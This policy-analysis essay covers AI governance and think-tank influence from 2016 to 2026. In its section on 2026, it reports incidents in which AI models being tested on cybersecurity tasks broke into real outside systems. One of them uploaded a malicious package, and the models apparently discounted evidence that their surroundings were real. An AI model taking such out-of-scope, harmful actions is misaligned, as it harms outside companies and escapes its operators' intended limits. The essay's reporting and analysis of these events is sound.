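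President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a category of powerful general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. For example, a model might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

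The order required companies training the largest models that met this definition to tell the government about their plans, security and safety test results, including any tests of whether a model could copy itself. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later used in SB 1047. A risk that the White House had left to researchers in 2016 was now one of the reasons for a legal obligation, though only to report.

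Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which names "unintended issues of control" alongside deliberate misuse and says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and does not use the word "extinction". The governments promised joint research and national policies suited to each country. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, so a government could sign without planning new regulation.

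### The Center's 28 concerns

In May 2024, a year after its tech panic report, the Center for Data Innovation published *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (Omaar and Castro, 2024), the institutes' most useful contribution to this question. The paper covers 28 concerns about AI and recommends a response to each.

| Response | Number of concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation aimed at AI | 4 | Government surveillance, harmful decisions, fraud |
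| General regulation | 6 | Data breaches, election deepfakes, easier bioweapons |
| AI policy without regulation | 8 | Superintelligence, new biological threats, cyberattacks, discrimination |
| General policy without regulation | 5 | Displaced workers, political bias |
| Nothing new | 5 | Mass unemployment, technology monopolies |

This is much better than a list of myths, because a reader can accept one judgement and reject the next. The section on existential risk is also fairer to the other side than the institutes' earlier work. Omaar and Castro describe three routes to disaster: an accident with a system whose goals don't match human values, deliberate misuse, and disruption of something like the nuclear balance. They set the danger aside as "hypothetical" and "unprovable", and compare it with the chance of finding hostile aliens, which doesn't paralyse policy on radio signals or space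 exploration.

The comparison to aliens is weak because people are spending billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence. Dismissing claims as "unprovable" also sets too high a standard, as Adam Thierer did in 2023 when he demanded conclusive proof. But Omaar and Castro's proposal is better than their argument for it. They proposed a public institute to find agreed signs of artificial general intelligence, design tests for it, define levels of it, and decide what researchers should do if they ever identify it. Such an institute would make some of the "unprovable" claims measurable. President Obama had suggested something similar in 2016, when he told Wired there was "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks for general intelligence.

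Omaar and Castro took biological weapons more seriously. They called the threat from chatbots legitimate but small, because chatbots helped users "step over a curb" to information they could already find. They wanted laboratories that rent out equipment online to check who their customers were and what they were making. They also wanted federal agencies to develop tests for dangerous abilities in specialised tools that design new molecules, since legislators could not write sensible rules without such tests. Their assessment of chatbots fitted those of 2024 but might not hold for more capable ones.

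The main gap in the sorting of risks is that Omaar and Castro discuss misaligned goals as a danger of "God-like" AI, although less capable models can also escape their operators' control.

### From the House task force to the Action Plan

In December 2024 a bipartisan task force of the House of Representatives published its report on AI. Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024) counts 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for laws against catastrophic risk, welcomed the report overall but found the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote, and no discussion of AI agents escaping human control.

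Thierer, who had spoken at one of the task force's closed sessions, was delighted with the report. In *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he called it a "return to normalcy". He contrasted it with a Senate hearing of May 2023 at which, as he recalled, one senator proposed starting from the premise that AI wants to kill us. He also admitted that the report left the task force's position on AI safety ambiguous. That description is fairer than calling the report a victory for either side, because the report left out some risks without refuting them.

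Nineteen months later Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-chaired the task force, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which does cover loss of control. Models had become far more capable in the meantime, which may have made him more worried about that risk. But he also wanted to preempt state laws, and a federal safety law was the obvious thing to offer Democrats in exchange.

The Trump administration cancelled Biden's order on its first day in office. Vice President JD Vance explained the new attitude at a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He promised a plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a line that heads The Spectator's *JD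 Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He stressed the dangers of government censorship and of excessive regulation, which he thought would protect established companies.

R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a vision of permissionless innovation, a reasonable description. But Vance also said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", a caveat that Hodges (2025) quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

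The AI Action Plan of July 2025 showed which risks officials still treated as credible. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) described it as a plan for American dominance, and most of it concerns building and selling AI. It also recommends research into how to control models and how to work out why they do what they do, which is called interpretability. The stated reason for this research is that soldiers can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists tests of models, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's other priorities.

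Readers disagreed about how much the plan's call for such research mattered. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours safeguards, put the call "at the heart" of the plan. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) listed interpretability first among several high-stakes gaps and suggested that Washington might have to do more. "Gap" is a little harsh, since the plan does ask for the research, but it sets no budget for it and requires nothing of developers. Strikingly, the complaint came from one of the six institutes. The administration had returned to roughly the White House position of 2016, which treated loss of control as a matter for scientists.

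On September 18, 2025, the day Thierer urged a House subcommittee to preempt state laws, other policymakers met elsewhere in the Capitol to discuss how AI might escape control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that they considered which warning signs to look for and which "no-regrets" actions government could take, meaning actions worth taking even if the fear proves wrong. The same argument had been made in 2016, with less urgency.

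### What moved officials in 2026

Officials acted mainly on cybersecurity risks. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called his administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. Under the order, intelligence and security agencies design classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. If a model is capable enough, its developer may give the government 30 days to examine it before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

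The review is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that it could fail if developers declined, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days was too short. It also described a shift from "safety", such as whether a model follows human values, to "security", such as protecting AI from attack. Still, an administration that had mocked hand-wringing sixteen months earlier now wanted to inspect models before release. According to the Research Service, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

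Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, in which he said these systems should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Commanders want weapons they can control, so control was a requirement even for officials with no interest in superintelligence.

Members of Congress had varied worries about AI. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a subcommittee discussion in April as having taken "a turn toward the existential". One member was concerned about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about fake pornographic images. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from killing an enemy. This is an unusual version of the worry that people could lose control of AI.

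Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Google and Meta confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

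These incidents support both sides to some extent. People made the original mistake and had asked the models to hack something. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The models did something their developers had not intended, but nothing suggests that people could not stop them. The break-ins were therefore small failures of control, of the kind AAAI had in mind in 2016. They don't show that a model would resist being switched off, and four cases can't give a failure rate without the number of tests that went well.

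The break-ins also became public too late to explain Washington's first actions. Trump signed his order eight weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure, and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act one week before it. Unless officials knew of the incidents privately, AI's growing hacking ability better explains the order. The break-ins' effect is clearer in September, when the sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill cited them by name as a reason to ban superintelligence.

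Officials abroad also used stronger language that autumn. In November 2026 Qiushi, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. China's economic planning agency had also said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The essay and the announcement slightly weaken Daniel Castro's claim that China would carry on regardless, since its officials evidently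 see some of the same danger, but they don't show that China would accept a limit on its own models.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He can't impose such a framework himself. Al Jazeera reported the call in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

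| Document or statement | Is loss of control named? | How it ranks | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | Yes, as a speculative possibility | Below existing safety, security and privacy problems | Research and monitoring |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Yes, in a definition | Third example, after weapons and cyberattacks | Developers report plans and test results |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Beside misuse | Research and national policies, none binding |
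| House task force, December 2024 | Not discussed, according to its critics | Unranked | None |
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | No | Safety comes after opportunity | Avoid precautionary rules |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Indirectly, as a research problem | Below building and selling AI | Research and federal testing |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Not as a test for review | Below hacking ability | Voluntary review before release |
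| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes | One of several catastrophic risks | Audits, incident reports, power to suspend a model |
| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | Yes, including a threat to human survival | Among the main challenges of governing AI | None binding |
| Guterres, November 2026 | AI risks in general | Unranked | Global framework within a year |

Federal officials shared several of the Center's 2024 judgements. Omaar and Castro listed cyberattacks among the concerns that needed AI policy but no regulation, and a voluntary review based on government tests fits that description. The Action Plan called for companies that make DNA to order to check their customers, which is close to the screening Omaar and Castro had proposed for laboratories. Officials and the Center agreed on superintelligence only as long as officials were content with research. By 2026, California, New York and the EU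 had imposed binding duties on developers of the largest models, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. Officials could have reached the same conclusions without the institutes, so the agreement does not show that the institutes influenced them.

### Doubters who wanted stricter rules

Some sceptics of superintelligence supported regulation. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, known for a critique of large language models, objected that it ignored the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They asked for laws requiring companies to be open about their systems. That July, Mark MacCarthy argued in *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, published by the Brookings Institution, that policymakers should prioritise the more immediate harms.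 In 2025, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called general AI a myth in Tech Policy Press.

These writers agree with Atkinson that talk of extinction is overblown, but they draw the opposite conclusion about law. Atkinson thinks the talk threatens innovation, while Bender and Hanna think it helps AI companies, partly as marketing and partly because debating the distant future postpones awkward questions about the present.

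The documents of 2023 don't give much support to the claim that one fear crowds out the others. Biden's order covered discrimination, privacy and workers at much greater length than loss of control, and the Bletchley governments listed bias and privacy in the same declaration. The later record supports the claim better. In 2026 federal proposals on catastrophic risk advanced while Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination with a milder one, and Trump's June order is mainly about cybersecurity. But the administration opposed rules on AI bias for its own reasons, and would very likely have done so even without warnings about superintelligence.

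The break-ins also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones, because a company whose systems an AI model has entered has already been harmed. Someone who shares Bender's view could say that this is ordinary negligence by developers, and that calling it an escape excuses the people who connected the model to the internet. That is a good reason to hold developers responsible, which most people who fear loss of control also want.

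In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, academics who study AI and its effects, took a more moderate position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think human institutions will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They consider society's resilience, its ability to absorb damage and recover, the most neglected defence. Stronger defences in ordinary companies would have helped against Claude and Gemini that summer, and would be useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

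## How much of the change in law can be credited to the institutes

The documents justify giving the institutes only a little credit. R Street published the idea of a learning-period moratorium almost a year before a House committee approved one. This is the clearest case of an institute's proposal appearing in a bill, but the Senate removed the clause. When laws passed or bills failed as the institutes wanted, other people usually wanted the same result and had more power to get it.

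Influence is hard to measure partly because legislators look for research that supports what they already want. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Furnas and two colleagues of the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cite. Only 5 percent of those papers were cited by both the Democratic and Republican sides. When a Republican chairman quotes R Street, his staff may only have gone there to find support for a position he already held.

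Several groups also seek the same outcome. When R Street asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, seven other groups signed the same letter and much of the technology industry was lobbying for a veto too, so nobody can determine how much credit for the veto each deserves.

The institutes often want bills to fail, and most bills fail anyway. Suppose nine in ten AI bills fail regardless of who opposes them. An institute that opposed 20 bills would then expect 18 of them to fail even if it influenced no votes. To demonstrate influence, it would have to show that the bills it opposed failed more often than similar bills it ignored. Even that comparison would be rough, because an institute probably spends its time on the bills most likely to pass.

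### Three grades of evidence

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea appears in an institute's text and later in a bill | The institute published the idea first, and legislators could have taken it from there | Whether they did | R Street's moratorium |
| A legislator cites an institute or invites it to testify | The legislator's office knew the work and found it useful | Whether it changed anyone's mind | Daniel Castro's Senate testimony in 2017 |
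| A law or veto agrees with an institute | The institute got some of what it wanted | Whether the institute had anything to do with it | Newsom's veto of SB 1047 |

Shared wording is much stronger evidence that a bill drew on a report than a shared idea alone. The House clause had little wording in common with Adam Thierer's post, and someone else could have thought of an AI moratorium from the precedent of the internet tax moratorium. Axel Voss's letter about the cost of the EU's AI Act is a clearer case of borrowing because its wording closely matches the Center for Data Innovation's, but the letter only asked for a new assessment.

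Citations are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. Tran and colleagues also describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a public comment. They often cited comments they were rejecting, and Love thinks they did this to build a record that would stand up in court. Members of Congress don't have to answer comments, so when they cite a think tank they usually approve of it, but that doesn't mean the think tank persuaded them.

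The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule can match a group's preferences even if the group has not captured the regulator. Critics of the institutes should accept this standard, and so should the institutes when they accuse safety groups of capturing Congress.

A government job is better evidence than any of these that a person shaped policy. Dean Ball, who reportedly helped draft the AI Action Plan, is the obvious example. But Ball expects much more from AI than Thierer does, and it is hard to say how much of Ball's contribution came from Mercatus.

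### What researchers have measured

Tran and colleagues collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They dropped very short comments and mass mailings, then used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. In comments of the same length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. This doesn't fit one theory of industry influence, which predicts that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material and so would fill their comments with sources.

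Many commenters also cited their own work. Thirty-eight organisations made 55 percent of these citations, and 13 of the 38 were civil society groups. Castro did the same when he cited ITIF's myths report to the Senate.

Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of source. This is generous, since an advocate can cite a hundred papers that all support the same position, and the researchers didn't examine how commenters used their sources. They also couldn't test influence, because many of the 40 proposals never became rules.

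*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts, held in January and February 2024, about how companies influence AI policy. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks, but nobody who worked for a developer of general AI models.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
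|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering discussion towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Wei and colleagues treat think tanks as one of the intermediaries through which companies can reach officials. Eight of the 17 interviews were with people at think tanks, who know the field but have some reason not to see their own employers as intermediaries for companies.

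Most of those interviewed did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a result that harms the public interest, and people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed and describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Events between the two papers included the moratorium and the first large campaign groups.

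The two sides also disagree about what companies would do with their influence. In the classic theory, large firms ask for strict rules that keep out smaller rivals. Most of the experts interviewed feared instead that companies would get weak rules or none. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors, but uses this to argue against a central regulator. It argues that such a regulator would face pressure from the many other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities, hospitals and media companies. This is a good point, since the New York taxi group that wanted a 50-year ban on self-driving cars was applying this kind of pressure.

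In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and argues that they made some forms of regulation look impractical or even un-American.

But a witness's employer is a poor guide to what the witness asks for. At the first of those hearings, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for a federal agency to license powerful models, which was far from what R Street wanted. Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who all take catastrophic risk seriously, testified at the next one. Democrats controlled the Senate at the time. Thierer testified to House committees three times in 2025, when Republicans controlled the House, which suggests that invitations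 depend heavily on which party controls the chamber.

These studies show who supplies evidence, who gets heard and what insiders believe, but none estimates how much a particular think tank changed a particular law.

### Who pays the institutes

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists about 60 donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, one of them anonymous. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and SpaceX. SpaceX now owns Elon Musk's AI company, and Musk, who runs SpaceX, is a winner of ITIF's Luddite Award. The list doesn't give individual amounts, so a reader can't tell whether Microsoft gave $11,000 or $1 million.

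ITIF says its donors don't set its conclusions. The World Economic Forum's page *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* describes an internal code of ethics that includes "independence from external direction or bias". Outsiders can't check how well such a code works, but the donor list offers some support for ITIF's claim, because the donors want different things. Universal Music and Disney own songs and films that AI companies would like to use for training. Anthropic's chief executive opposed the ten-year moratorium, while some of the other companies' investors wanted a single light national rule. ITIF also takes money from foundations, including a 2020 Hewlett Foundation grant, *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, of $100,000 over two years.

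Still, nearly all the companies on the list sell or use AI and would save money if the rules were lighter. They also don't need to change anyone's conclusions to influence the debate. Robert Atkinson would very likely have thought fears of AI overblown without corporate money, and a company that agrees with him can pay for him to say so more often. ITIF could therefore be sincere about its independence while its donors still affected the debate by getting one sincere opinion heard much more often than others.

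R Street is less specific about its donors. It said in 2020 that its money came from foundations, corporations and individuals (R Street Institute, 2020). It says it accepts no government funding "to maintain its independence", although it took a potentially forgivable federal loan during the pandemic. Its website links to its tax filings, but the public versions need not name donors. The 2020 filing, available from ProPublica, shows revenue of $12.7 million, almost all of it from contributions.

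An outside estimate comes from InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center. It found that left-leaning foundations such as Hewlett gave 26 percent of R Street's contributions from 2012 to 2017, and 71 percent of what it received from foundations. Foundations as a whole must then have given

0.26 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent of the total, which leaves more than 60 percent from companies, individuals and anyone else. The left-leaning money is a small point in R Street's favour, because R Street's work on AI is plainly not left-leaning. But one of those donors was the Energy Foundation, which was presumably not paying for opinions about AI.

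Critics of Mercatus and Cato usually ask about funding from the Koch family rather than from technology companies. Charles Koch helped found Cato, and Koch money has supported Mercatus. Koch money also helped start the centre at Utah State University where Chris Koopman worked before founding the Abundance Institute, though this doesn't show who funds the Abundance Institute now. Mercatus, Cato and the Abundance Institute are charities and must publish tax returns, which give their total income but, like R Street's, need not name donors. The Kochs were funding free-market research decades before companies began selling AI chatbots, so their support is a poor reason to call these institutes a front for the AI industry. It does help explain why several institutes with similar opinions exist.

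### Who pays the safety groups

The institutes make a similar accusation in return. The R Street Institute uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Baptists and bootleggers", named after two groups that both liked bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were closed. In R Street's version, the Baptists are advocacy groups that meet repeatedly with legislators, making some views of a new technology respectable and pushing others aside until policy is mostly about harms and controls. The bootleggers are large companies that then bend the new rules so that they hurt smaller rivals.

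This has happened in other industries, but it doesn't explain the frontier safety bills well. Much of the industry fought SB 1047, and SB 53 puts most of its costs on the large firms that are supposed to benefit. The account of how advocates try to persuade legislators is more accurate. It also applies to R Street, which runs an evening course for congressional staff.

The complaint about concentrated funding is stronger. Much of the money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Next Web reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. Open Philanthropy's earlier listed grants include $2.5 million to GovAI, which researches AI governance, and nearly $1.2 million to the Safe AI Forum for policy work. It also gave $10,000 for a conference of the abundance movement,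 so not all of its money goes to people who want to slow development.

Coefficient Giving accepts part of the criticism. It has written that many policy groups need a wider range of funders because a group's sources of money affect its position and influence. A conservative group, for instance, does better with recognisably conservative donors. Coefficient Giving is making a point about effectiveness and doesn't concede that the money distorts anyone's research. But groups that depend on one funder may all share its blind spots, just as six institutes that share staff and authors may have blind spots in common.

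In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) tied organisations that warn about AI to Anthropic's allies. The connection matters because Anthropic could gain if rules hurt its rivals more than itself. But Anthropic is also on ITIF's donor list, so if Anthropic's money discredits the groups that receive it, it discredits ITIF too.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs fellowships that train people with technical knowledge and help them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon's first funder was Open Philanthropy, an early backer of OpenAI. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight,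 a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for such fellows to work on laws that their funder cares about.

Horizon replied that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Fellows may lean one way even without screening, because people who apply to work on AI policy are probably more worried about AI than most. But every fellow works for an office that chose to take them and can ignore their advice. If the fellowships were meant to capture Congress, they had little success up to 2024. The House task force's December 2024 report hardly mentioned catastrophic risk, and Congress had passed no law about it.

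### Company money

Companies have far more to spend than any think tank. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Companies usually spend on elections through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors before the 2026 midterms. The center wants limits on such spending, and argues that corporations tend to get the policies they paid for.

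The $180 million funded groups that wanted different policies. The Leading the Future network wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its main donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic was a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that safety groups and their donors had spent $48 million by October, some of which may also be counted in the $79 million.

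The largest fight was over one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

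Hashim and Irwin (2026) concluded in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that voters wanted regulation and that no amount of campaign money could overcome this. They thought public reaction to rogue AI incidents had made it untenable to override state laws without an equivalent federal standard. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

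Lost elections don't prove that the money had no effect. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates open to AI regulation, told Curi he feared that politicians would keep quiet if a rich and ruthless group might come after them. Such a threat can work without the group spending anything, and no election filing would record it. But Leading the Future only started in August 2025, after the SB 1047 veto, the end of Biden's order on AI and the Senate's vote on the moratorium. The super PACs therefore could not have influenced any of these, though ordinary lobbying could have.

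### Party control, China and gridlock

The change of party in the White House best explains the change in federal policy in January 2025. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to cancel Biden's order on AI, months before the AI companies began the heavy political spending that Campaign Legal Center dates to late that year. Party explains much less outside the White House, since a Democrat vetoed SB 1047 and Republican governors and senators helped defeat the moratorium. It also does not explain why Trump turned to reviewing powerful models in June 2026.

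Officials talk about China constantly, and some surely mean it. The rivalry probably makes officials of both parties more reluctant to slow American companies down, but it can't explain why they regulated more in some years than in others. It was already intense under Biden, who restricted the sale of advanced chips to China and still wanted safety reports from American developers. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump cancelled Biden's order, too late to have prompted the cancellation. Fear of China can also favor regulation, since a government that thinks of AI as a weapon has good reason to inspect it.

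The remaining explanation is gridlock, which accounts for most of Congress's inaction. Leading the Future cited the Senate's 60-vote threshold against its opponents, telling Curi that anyone serious about AI safety needed a broad coalition. Tran and colleagues note that scholars have linked gridlock to presidents' growing use of executive orders, and both Biden and Trump made AI policy that way. Frontier safety laws did pass in California and New York, where Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature. But gridlock is not a complete explanation, because lobbying and party quarrels are part of the reason bills can't get 60 votes.

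Congress's record provides a rough test of the institutes' power. They wanted Congress to leave AI alone, which a gridlocked Congress would have done without them. They also wanted Congress to override the states, which it could do only by passing a law. R Street had asked for this since May 2024, with support from the White House and much of the industry, but Congress had still not done it when the Democrats won both houses in November 2026.
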